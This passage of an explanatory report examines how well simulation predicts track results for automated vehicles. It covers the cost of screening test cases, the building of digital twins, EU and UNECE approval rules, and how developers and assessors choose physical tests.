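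The behaviour of other road users is harder to check. The J-turn, robot and model-car experiments included no other road users, and Volvo's moving target followed a programmed path. These tests therefore provide almost no evidence on whether simulated results hold when people react to the car, even though 50 of the studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review were about making simulated traffic more realistic.

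Engineers can isolate this cause by replacing a simulated pedestrian with the recorded path of a real one and leaving everything else unchanged. If the verdict changes, the pedestrian model was responsible. But the recording is valid only while the simulated car drives roughly as the real one did, because a pedestrian who paused might have kept walking if the car had stopped sooner. To test models of road users who react to the car, engineers need recordings of many people in similar situations. They can then check whether simulated pedestrians, for example, pause, walk on and turn back about as often as real ones.

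### Imprecise replays

Sometimes the simulator is accurate, but the results differ because the track test did not reproduce the simulated scenario exactly. At Volvo, manual driving at the start of each run put the cars in slightly different positions, and the target vehicle could have trouble following its planned path. Engineers can isolate this cause by rerunning the simulation with the positions and speeds measured on the track.

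Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian who starts moving after 7 seconds, but on the track the dummy starts half a second late and the car doesn't hit it. If the simulated car also avoids the pedestrian with a 7.5-second delay, the simulator has correctly predicted the track run. The original collision shouldn't be called a false alarm, because the 7-second case hasn't been tested on the track.

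A team should therefore record how often the track results agree with the original simulations and how often they agree with the new ones. The first rate, which is affected by any crew errors, measures how well screening predicted the track results, and the second measures the simulator's accuracy.

### Different results from identical simulations

Repeated simulations of the same scenario can also give different results, as they did at GoMentum. In the robot study, each of the 17 patterns that the real robot passed was simulated twice. Three of those runs failed, and because three is an odd number, at least one pattern must have failed once and passed once.

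The J-turn results also suggest that simulations run under identical conditions can give different verdicts. Neither the lighting nor the length of time simulated afterwards could affect the manoeuvre, so the 1,152 trials amounted to 192 conditions, each run six times. If identical conditions always gave the same verdict, the number of successes would be a multiple of six, but it was 195.

This variation limits how much agreement anyone can expect. If a test case fails with probability q in simulation and p on the track, the chance that one simulated run and one track run disagree is

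p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Even if the simulator were perfect, with p and q both equal to 0.3, a single simulated run would disagree with a single track run 42% of the time. Engineers can measure the variation in simulation by repeating the run. To find its source, they can fix the random numbers and make the simulator wait for the driving software at every step. If the results become identical, uncontrolled randomness or message timing caused the differences. Repeating the track run is just as important, because p is also unknown.

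Several simulation errors can occur at once and cancel each other out. If simulated sensors detect a pedestrian too early but the simulated brakes are too weak, the simulated car may still stop where the real one does. An engineer who corrects only the brakes will then make the simulator agree less often with the track, even though the model has improved. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend experiments that vary these errors separately and together. They also want public collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 188 report no public code, data or other test material.

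## Do the efficiency gains hold up?

When a simulated failure recurs on the track, engineers have found a real fault, but they might have found it without a simulator. Screening saves track time only if other ways of choosing test cases would find fewer failures for the same money.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would compare three lists of test cases on the same track: one from screening, one drawn at random from the same scenario, and one written by experienced test engineers who haven't seen the simulation results. The car, software version and safety rule would stay the same. The crew would shuffle the runs so that weather and practice affect every list equally.

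The engineers' list is the more important benchmark. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, real-world testing currently relies on manually designed scenarios, and time and cost limit how many a team can run.

On the same budget, a team that doesn't use a simulator can do more track runs. Suppose the digital twin and the screening cost as much as 60 track runs. Then 20 screened runs should be compared with 80 runs chosen without a simulator. If 62.5% of the screened runs fail, as at GoMentum, they produce 12.5 failures on average. The 80 unscreened runs would produce the same number if about 16% of them failed.

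Both teams also need to agree on what counts as a failure. Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper and 0.95 metres from the side. Their 2.5-metre limit therefore left about 40 centimetres in front of the car but 1.55 metres beside it. The run in which the car hit the dummy scored −0.44, whereas measuring from the bodywork would have given −2.5. Some runs broke the rule without coming near a collision. If only collisions count, the failure rate of the screened runs drops from five in eight to one in eight.

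With 36 different cases on each list, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 62.5% and 30%. It would take 108 runs, or only a little over four days at the GoMentum pace.

### Evidence from real hardware

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a full-size car. Fremont and colleagues argue that a few manually chosen tests could not have revealed the pattern of failures, but they didn't ask an engineer to try. Both failing cases they took to the track combined a pause close to the three-second maximum with a walk close to the four-metre minimum. An engineer who started with the extremes of each range might have found that region within a few runs.

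Stocco and colleagues came closest to a physical comparison with random selection by having a model car drive all 86 combinations that had passed in simulation. Choosing the combinations in which the network had been least certain raised the failure rate by a factor of 1.7. The researchers also tried ranking the cases by how far the car strayed from the lane centre, but dropped that measure because it didn't work. Since they chose the measure using the same physical results, the factor would probably be smaller on new cases. The selection also missed four of the 25 real failures, or 16%, which the researchers report as "just 5%" because they divide by all 86 cases.

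For the small robot that Sohail and colleagues tested, screening raised the failure rate by a factor of only 1.3. They compared their guided search with an unguided one only in simulation, because every physical run required manual set-up, battery monitoring and a reset. The guided search had a median success rate of 70%, against 54% for the unguided one, but it took a median of 99 minutes instead of 63, so even this comparison did not give both methods the same computing time.

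These factors are small partly because failures were common. If 72% of cases fail, as they did among the robot's chosen patterns, even a perfect selection method can find failures only 1.4 times as often as random choice. The possible gain is much larger for a car that rarely fails.

Comparisons within simulation are easier to find. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports up to 275% better performance than random search, and 30 to 115% more collision scenarios than a leading existing method. Sorokin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the methods equal time and checking how varied the failures were. Neither study used a real vehicle, so neither can show a reduction in track runs.

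### The break-even rule

Suppose a crew wants to see m failing runs. If a share q₀ of its runs fail without screening, it needs m/q₀ runs on average. With screening, a share q₁ fail and it needs m/q₁. Each run avoided saves c, the cost of a track run, so screening pays when

fixed cost < m × c × (1/q₀ − 1/q₁)

The fixed cost covers the digital twin, the simulated runs and the work of checking both.

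In the GoMentum tests, q₁ was 0.625, or 1.6 track runs per failure. Without screening, the crew would need 50 runs per failure if q₀ is 0.02, about 31 times as many, or ten if q₀ is 0.10, about six times as many. Both values of q₀ are assumptions. The 2% is the failure rate in simulation, and the 10% is a plausible rate for a worse car or a better way of choosing cases by hand.

A team needs track prices to estimate what its test runs cost. Mcity's *How to schedule time on the test track* lists rates that took effect in November 2025. Nonmember companies pay $8,652 a day for the whole track, $1,760 a day for one of Mcity's vehicles, and $163 an hour for a technician or driver. Members pay roughly half as much.

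At non-member rates, a GoMentum-style day with one vehicle and eight people working eight hours would cost $20,844. Spread over 25 runs, that is $834 a run, of which $346 is for the track. A developer would normally bring its own car and staff, and the total leaves out the dummy and its platform, so this is only a rough price. It gives the following break-even points for ten failing runs:

| Failure rate without screening | Track runs without screening | Track runs with screening | Runs saved | Break-even fixed cost |
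| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 500 | 16 | 484 | $404,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 84 | $70,000 |
| 30% | 33 | 16 | 17 | $14,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | 4 | $3,300 |

The case for screening therefore depends mostly on how well the crew would choose cases without it. If 30% of an engineer's chosen cases fail, the budget for the entire simulation effort is $14,000, less than one day at Mcity costs at these rates.

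The uncertainty in q₁ matters less. GoMentum's eight runs are compatible with any rate from 24% to 91%, but with q₀ at 10%, the break-even point varies only from about $49,000 to $74,000 across that range. A team would learn much less about its savings from eight more screened runs than from a few dozen random ones.

The figure of $834 per run also makes screening look slightly better than it is. Set-up took half of the GoMentum day, but a crew that left its equipment in place for a long random campaign could make 32 to 48 runs in an eight-hour day. The cost per run would fall to between $434 and $651, and the break-even points would fall in proportion.

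### The cost of missed failures

The rule counts the failures a crew finds but leaves out those it misses. Suppose a scenario has 10,000 test cases, of which 200 would fail on the real car. The simulator flags 214 cases, including about 134, or two thirds, of the real failures. These illustrative numbers combine a failure rate from GoMentum's simulations, the share of flagged cases that failed on its track, and the share of physical failures that simulation caught in the robot study.

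A crew that replays all 214 flagged cases needs about nine days at 25 runs a day and finds 134 failures. The other 66 lie among the 9,786 cases that passed in simulation, where only 0.67% of cases fail. To have a 95% chance of meeting just one of them, the crew would need about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 66/9,786) ≈ 440

random track runs. That is nearly 18 days and, at $834 a run, about $367,000. Before screening, when 2% of all cases failed, 148 random runs would have given the same chance of meeting a failure. Screening removes the failures that the simulator can reproduce, so the ones that remain are harder to find.

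Selecting passes by a measure such as the network's uncertainty could reduce the number of runs. If failures were 1.7 times as common among the selected passes, as they were for the model car, the crew would need about 260 runs instead of 440, which is still more than it needed to replay every flagged case.

As cars improve, screening saves more test runs, but the failures it misses become harder to find. Suppose the developers fix nine tenths of the faults, leaving 20 real failures in the 10,000 cases, while the simulator's error rates stay the same. The simulator now flags about 95 cases, of which 13 are real failures. Six out of seven replays are false alarms, yet finding ten failures still takes only 71 screened runs, compared with 5,000 random ones. But a 95% chance of finding a failure the simulator missed now takes about 4,450 runs, or 178 days on the track.

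In *Challenges for the evaluation of automated driving systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's driving system through some of the hardest available track tests for driver assistance. It avoided a collision in every run, even after the testers made some of the tests harder, for instance by having another car cut in three metres ahead instead of 7.5. Experts had designed those tests for much simpler systems, so the result doesn't show how well an engineer could do at designing tests to make this particular car fail. But it does suggest that the failure rate on a standard list of expert-designed tests can be near zero, and a good simulator would save the most track runs when failures are that rare.

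### Building a digital twin

Applying the break-even rule requires the cost of the digital twin, which hardly anyone publishes. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls realistic twins "very expensive" to build and maintain, with Mcity as its example. But it gives prices only for using the physical test track and a real car, about $2,400 a day for University of Michigan faculty and $400 for a vehicle.

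Thomas, Gedela and colleagues (2026) describe the work of building a digital twin in *Constructing a Digital Twin of a Physical Testbed*. They started with about one square kilometre of OpenStreetMap, a map that anyone can edit, and added government elevation data. They then scanned the site with a lidar-equipped car, cleaned the scan, turned it into a surface and aligned it with the roads. They placed signs, barriers and plants using photographs and satellite images, and filmed the buildings from a drone to make three-dimensional models. Several of these steps rely heavily on manual work, which the researchers say limits scaling up, but they don't report how many hours it took.

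The result still needed correcting. Importing the elevation data moved the map's origin, which disrupted the physics in other programs. Later, two programs both advanced the simulator's clock, so it moved two steps at a time instead of one. The finished map differed from a scan of the real site by 1.83 metres on one measure of typical error, partly because of misplaced objects and vegetation. A misplaced tree may not matter, but a kerb 1.83 metres out of place could easily reverse the result of a pedestrian test with a 2.5-metre limit.

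Automation is reducing the labour. *Automated Digital Content Creation from Point Clouds and Image Data* (2024) describes software that turns images or laser scans into a map for the CARLA simulator within hours, with under 20 minutes of human work. However, the software's labels for roads, buildings and other surfaces overlapped with hand-made ones by only 55% on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's slide deck *Rapid and Scalable Digital Twin Creation* proposes a system that aims to deliver twins in hours instead of months at a tenth of the cost, but it gives no measured results.

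Low accuracy may limit the uses of a digital twin built with little manual work. Zhao, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Digital Twin Construction for Highway Scenarios Using LiDAR Point Clouds*, generated motorway maps this way, with a typical sideways error of 74 centimetres. That could be accurate enough for a test in which another car brakes ahead, but not for a lane-keeping test, since errors were typically 10 to 30 centimetres when the German lane-keeping simulation raised its false alarms.

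Besides a map, the digital twin needs models of the team's own vehicle, including its brakes, tyres, sensors and delays, and checking those models requires additional physical tests.

### Reuse and new software

Sharing maps can nearly eliminate the cost of making them. The Robot Report's *Mcity says open-source digital twin enables cheaper autonomous vehicle testing* (2024) covers Mcity's release of a digital twin that anyone can use. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, distributes CARLA maps with traffic data from the same places, so researchers don't have to build a map for each site.

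A shared digital twin lasts only as long as someone maintains it. Fremont and colleagues offered theirs as a free download with maps in four formats, but it was hosted on the website for LG's simulator, which LG no longer develops.

Teams can also spread the cost over many versions of their own software. Let B be the cost of building the twin, u the cost of updating it and repeating the screening for each version, and S the track costs saved per version. If S is greater than u, the twin pays for itself after

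B / (S − u)

versions. If S is smaller than u, it never does.

Suppose the twin costs $200,000 and each version adds $10,000 in upkeep (both figures are invented), and the crew wants five failing runs per version at $834 a run. If 2% of unscreened runs fail, screening saves about $202,000 per version before upkeep and pays for itself by the second version. At 10%, it saves $35,000 per version and takes eight versions to pay for itself. At 30%, it saves about $7,200 per version, which is less than the upkeep, so every new version increases the loss.

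An update also makes old results less useful. Repeating GoMentum's 1,294 simulations with new software would take mostly computing time, but repeating the track tests would take eight people another day. The failures of two different lane-keeping systems on the same roads overlapped by 34%, which is the only figure that bears on how much of the old evidence would still apply. Two versions of one system should share more failures, but a team that replays only last year's failures will mostly learn whether its old faults are still fixed.

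### What a track day can hold

GoMentum's four hours of set-up served a single junction. If screening had picked 25 cases spread over five junctions, with the same set-up at each, the crew would have needed 20 hours of set-up for about four hours of driving, or 24 hours instead of eight for the same number of runs. A selection rule that favours variety therefore increases the average time per run, and the break-even rule does not account for this if c is fixed.

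Repeat runs also use up test slots. In one marginal case at GoMentum, the car's closest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, so a single run would have been unreliable. If every case needs three runs, a 25-run day covers eight cases.

A pass on the track may not justify skipping a similar case that looks easier. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked two assumptions that would let one result cover neighbouring cases, using eight open-source driving systems. The first is that a car that passes a difficult test will also pass easier ones. The second is that a car that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started from any point along the way. Most of the eight systems violated these assumptions.

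The same researchers found that many methods for generating critical tests produce situations that no car could handle. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 8) = 21.6 metres

to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, braking can't prevent a collision. That case will fail in simulation and again on the track, and will count as a success for screening although it reveals no fault. Engineers can remove most such cases with this formula before they book the track, provided they also check whether the car could have steered around the pedestrian or should have slowed down earlier.

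Other scenarios are within the car's abilities but hard for the crew to stage. Fremont and colleagues originally wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance. The platform didn't support that and estimating the distance by eye was inaccurate, so they rewrote the scenario around a time delay. Schnelle and colleagues had a different problem. Waymo's sensors could see a dummy behind a parked car before the dummy moved, so the car slowed down early and the emergency never arose. The testers had to hide the dummy behind larger vehicles, such as trucks. When the crew changes a scenario, it also has to simulate the new version before it can compare the simulation and track results.

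### Benefits outside the rule

Screening can reduce danger even when it saves no money. GoMentum's simulated car broke the safety rule in about 26 cases without endangering anyone, and the crew repeated only two of them on the track. In the J-turn study, simulation suggested a speed for the first real attempt, which is safer than finding the limit by trial and error in a real car.

The reduction is smaller than it may appear, though. A crew that wants ten failing runs will see ten with or without a simulator. With screening, the crew skips the many uneventful runs in between and knows in advance which runs are likely to fail. To reduce physical failures, engineers have to fix the faults they see in simulation and then check the repairs on the track.

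The value of diagnosing failures is harder to measure than the track time saved, and may be greater. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of their six unsafe runs to planning, because the car switched between giving way to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In another run, the car wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the run that ended in a collision, its perception software lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second.

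The repeat runs that looked wasteful made it possible to tell these faults apart. One test case produced both the collision and one of the planning failures, and another produced the prediction failure and two planning failures. If the crew had run each failing case only once, in the same order, it would have seen the perception and prediction faults but missed the planning fault, which caused most of the unsafe runs.

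## How do companies and regulators use the approach?

Approval authorities, like developers, can't test every case on a track. They also have to decide how far to trust simulations from a company that wants its car approved.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe divides the assessment of autonomous vehicles into "pillars". DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government guide, lists five: simulation, closed-site tests, open-road tests, an audit, and feedback from vehicles in service. Rules based on the pillars differ in how much each pillar can replace the others.

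### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU has separate rules for automated and fully automated vehicles. For automated vehicles, it relies on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. For fully automated vehicles, it has *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force. This regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

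At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment in force since March 2026, makes it possible to register unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking and adds tests for them.

UNECE's vehicle forum also adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in general on 24 June 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). One set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

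The other set, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

### Europe's list of physical tests

Under the EU rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer declares the limits within which its system works. The approval authority then chooses combinations of test parameters, such as the car's speed, the type of target and the curvature of the lane. It must carry out or witness a minimum list of tests, and it can add any scenario the car might meet within its declared operating conditions.

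The track tests cover lane keeping, lane changes, obstacles, following another vehicle, and vehicles that cut in or move aside to reveal something stationary. The obstacle section has 14 entries. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another the car turns right across the path of a cyclist at 15 km/h.

The regulation doesn't specify how many times the car must repeat a test. Running each of the 14 obstacle entries once would take two to four hours at the pace of the GoMentum tests, but the repeat runs there showed that a single run can be misleading.

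None of the 14 entries describes a pedestrian who pauses partway across. An authority that wanted to test the GoMentum scenario would have to add it, so the coverage of its tests depends a good deal on whether its staff think of the right additions.

Simulated results can count towards approval, but they can't replace the listed physical tests. Manufacturers mainly use them to support their claims about everything the authority doesn't test, especially scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer has to show that the car stays under control in those conditions too.

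The minimum list of tests limits the savings from hybrid testing, because a better simulator won't shorten it. A better simulator may reduce how many additional tests an authority asks for. It could also help the authority choose test parameters, since the manufacturer has to open its validation results for inspection. If the car passes narrowly in those results when a cyclist appears at a certain speed, the authority can set the track target to that speed.

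For valet parking, the European Commission gives the manufacturer more say by letting it select the relevant scenarios from a list, while the authority sets the pass-fail criteria and can add scenarios. The car may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. In one test, the crew takes the smallest object the car must detect and places it in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and just past the bottom of a ramp.

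The EU rules leave some doubt about mixed-reality tests. They define a test track as a place where other road users can be dummies or artificial signals fed to the car's sensors, but the section on physical tests gives only soft targets and moving platforms as examples of substitutes for real traffic. A manufacturer would be wise to ask the authority before using a virtual pedestrian in one of the listed tests.

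### When is a simulator credible?

Before simulated results can count, the manufacturer has to show that its simulation toolchain (the set of programs and models it uses) is credible. The European Commission requires a "simulation handbook" with the evidence. The technical work comes down to five tasks:

1. State what the toolchain is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid.
2. Check the code and estimate the numerical errors.
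3. Vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
4. Compare simulated results with real measurements.
5. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and models, calculate its effect on the results, and add a safety margin where needed.

The manufacturer must record which version of the simulation produced each result and show that its staff have the necessary training. If a model includes randomness, engineers must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly.

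The stopping-distance formula, d = vδ + v² / (2a), shows how the fifth task works for a car with speed v, braking delay δ and deceleration a. If the uncertainties in the delay and the deceleration are independent, with standard deviations u_δ and u_a, the uncertainty in the stopping distance is approximately

u_d = √[(v · u_δ)² + (v² · u_a / 2a²)²]

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and engineers know its delay to within 0.1 seconds and its deceleration, 8 metres per second squared, to within 0.8. These uncertainties change the stopping distance by 1.0 and 0.6 metres respectively, for a combined uncertainty of about 1.2 metres. With a safety margin of two standard deviations, or 2.4 metres, a simulated car that stops two metres from a pedestrian does not pass.

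If the engineers measure the delay on a track and halve its uncertainty, the margin falls to 1.6 metres and the same simulated run passes. Running more simulations with the old delay estimate would not have changed the result. The EU rules let the manufacturer choose the size of the margin, so the factor of two is only an illustration.

The calculation also covers only the errors that engineers have thought to include. If the real car fails to see the pedestrian, allowing for uncertainty about its brakes will not account for that failure. The method that Riedmaier and colleagues used to set their margin for lane keeping has the advantage that its paired runs can reveal such errors.

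Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets a threshold for how closely its simulation toolchain must match reality and justifies that threshold for the purpose of the test. The rules contain no general figure. The authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the toolchain.

This flexibility makes sense because the same error can reverse the result of one test case and make no difference in another. But a manufacturer may choose a threshold its simulator already meets, and an authority with less expertise may struggle to challenge it.

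The suggested measures of accuracy include detection rates, positions, speeds, time to collision and the moment when braking begins. The examples don't include the share of matching pass-fail verdicts. A manufacturer could therefore report very accurate speeds, as Volvo's engineers did in their correlation study, without counting the failures that the simulation missed. An authority that cares about these failures should ask for a table counting all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts, including cases that passed in simulation.

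### The new UN rules

According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global regulation by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the text's "center of gravity". Under the draft, authorities would judge whether the evidence, including simulation, is suitable, and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

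| | EU rules for fully automated vehicles | New UN rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the track cases? | The authority sets the parameters for a minimum list and can add scenarios | The manufacturer chooses its own tests, and the assessor chooses confirmatory ones |
| How many physical runs? | At least the listed tests, with no fixed number of repeats | Some track testing by the manufacturer, and more if the authority asks for it |
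| How closely must simulation match reality? | The manufacturer sets a threshold and justifies it | The toolchain must be credible, and the manufacturer must document its scope and limits |
| Can simulated results count? | Yes, but not in place of the listed physical tests | Yes, as evidence in the safety case |

Even confirmatory tests, the assessor's own check on the manufacturer's evidence, may not need a track. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance to UNECE that would let assessors run them virtually, provided the scenarios are within the toolchain's capabilities. A June amendment to the global regulation states to UNECE members that the regulation's detailed track provisions apply when confirmatory track testing "is conducted or required", which implies that some assessments may not include any.

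A confirmatory test run in the manufacturer's own simulator can reveal that the manufacturer picked favorable scenarios, but not that the simulator is wrong. If the simulated brakes respond too soon, the car will look safer than it is in every new scenario the assessor creates that involves braking. Assessors therefore need to run at least some confirmatory tests with a real car.

How companies and regulators apply the rules will depend largely on the accompanying guidance. The May 2026 draft of the guidance covers simulation credibility and confirmatory testing but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version for discussion in September. UNECE's working group also plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029.

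National rules may be stricter than the UN rules. China's representative told the drafting meeting in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the UN rules as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

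### Inside the companies

Companies publish less than regulators do about how they choose track tests. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. One of them, the managing director of a small Japanese company, said that developers rarely share comparable results or evaluation procedures.

The practitioners start with the function they need to check, such as parking or motorway driving, and its requirements. They then look for a test environment that can show whether the function meets those requirements. They described no fixed sequence of tests. A researcher at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer said software simulation may be enough for some functions but can't expose hardware failures or delays. To find those, the company needs tests with real components or a real vehicle.

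This is closer to the approach of Steimle and colleagues than to the formulas that rank cases by severity or information gain. The interviewees described combining requirements, coverage measures and experience, and some admitted that time and resources also affect how much they test.

Two of the nine said they try to move suitable tests into simulation because physical testing is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. But Song and colleagues conclude that different test environments produce different kinds of evidence and don't simply replace one another. If they are right, companies may use simulation mainly to run more tests, and may not spend much less on track testing.

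The interviews support the idea that a simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose but not another. Practitioners considered some simulators adequate for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception, where reflections, shadows and materials matter. They were also wary of automatically generated scenarios. An engineering manager in Belgium warned that searching for critical cases can produce situations unlike real driving.

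According to one practitioner, simulation results can be misleading even when the simulated world is accurate, because the software tested may differ from the software the car runs. Engineers often develop a neural network on powerful computers, then compress it to run on the car's smaller one. The compressed network may respond more slowly or give different outputs, so a simulated pass with the original network doesn't show that the compressed one would pass. Teams can reduce this problem by repeating the simulations after compression, preferably on the car's own computer.

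Volvo and Daimler Truck both included approaches to a stationary target in the comparisons they used to check their simulators. A crew can repeat this manoeuvre fairly accurately.

A new ISO standard may make these choices easier to compare. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes methods for ranking scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity. Each resulting test case specifies whether it should run in simulation, on a closed track or in the real world.

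A larger survey also found concern about the reality gap. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, collected 100 responses and asked 27 of the participants follow-up questions. The seven main demands they identified included a smaller gap between simulation and real-world testing, more varied rare cases and more comprehensive test criteria.

Neither study can show how common these views are in industry. In the survey, 59% of respondents worked at research institutes. The researchers sent 5,200 emails and received 206 responses (about 4%), then kept the 90 they judged best and added ten from a pilot. The interviews are closer to company practice, but seven of the nine interviewees were existing contacts of the research team, and nobody checked their accounts against company records.

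### Who should choose the track cases?

Regulators and industry disagree about how much freedom assessors should have to choose tests. In April 2026 SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed to UNECE that assessors could identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request more tests, but under "agreed upon protocols". SAE said any variations should be reasonable and within the toolchain's capabilities. In a related proposal to UNECE, it described confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests.

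The best argument for letting developers choose is that they know where their cars are weak. They have the fault reports, the sensor logs and thousands of simulated runs, while an outside assessor may have a system description and a few days on a track. Suppose the car fails in 1% of a scenario's test cases. An assessor who draws 20 at random has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

of finding even one failure. An engineer who knows that the car brakes late for pedestrians near parked vans could show it in the first run.

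Developers also know the limits of their tools. If an assessor asks for a swerve on ice and the tyre model has only been checked on dry asphalt, the simulated result is of little use. Agreeing on a protocol beforehand prevents such mismatches and gives the crew time to check whether the dummy can perform the movement.

The company that knows which scenarios its car fails in also has the strongest reason to leave them out of its tests. Even an honest developer will have blind spots, which are likely to affect its simulator and its list of scenarios in the same way. If nobody at the company has thought about pedestrians who turn back, the car may handle them badly, the simulator may not include them, and no track test will reveal the problem.

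Unseen tests drawn at random also let the assessor put an upper limit on the car's failure rate. If a car passes 20 such cases, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than 14% of the cases in that scenario. Passing 20 cases picked by the developer doesn't support this conclusion, because the car might fail all the others.

Advance notice weakens this evidence, but it can also make the car safer if the manufacturer learns of a missing scenario and repairs the underlying fault, rather than adjusting the software just to pass that case. The assessor can often tell which the manufacturer has done by changing the case slightly on the day of the test, for instance by making the pedestrian pause for 2.6 seconds instead of two.

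Unseen, randomly selected tests are good at exposing a broad weakness that a developer has left out of its evidence, but poor at finding a narrow one. If a weakness affects 5% of cases, 20 random tests have a 64% chance of including at least one affected case. If it affects one case in a thousand, the chance is only 2%. The ten track cases that the Michigan researchers chose for a Tesla could have revealed only a broad weakness.

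Some regulators have long wanted to combine standard tests with more specific ones. French proposals published by IRT SystemX (2020) called for this combination, with the specific tests based on how each vehicle would be used. The EU's rules similarly combine a public list of scenarios with parameters set by the authority.

Hybrid testing allows a stronger combination, in which the developer's knowledge would guide only part of the track testing. The developer could fix the software version and give the assessor its simulated pass/fail results for an entire scenario, including known failures. The assessor would then choose track cases from those results without warning, some from conditions where the developer identifies the car as weak and others at random from the simulated passes. The developer couldn't tune the car for the randomly chosen cases.

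If the real car failed three of 20 scenarios chosen at random from those it had passed in simulation, it would probably fail at least 3% of all those scenarios on the track, and possibly as many as 38%. The manufacturer would have to do more than fix three faults, because the assessor would have good reason to doubt every other simulated pass.
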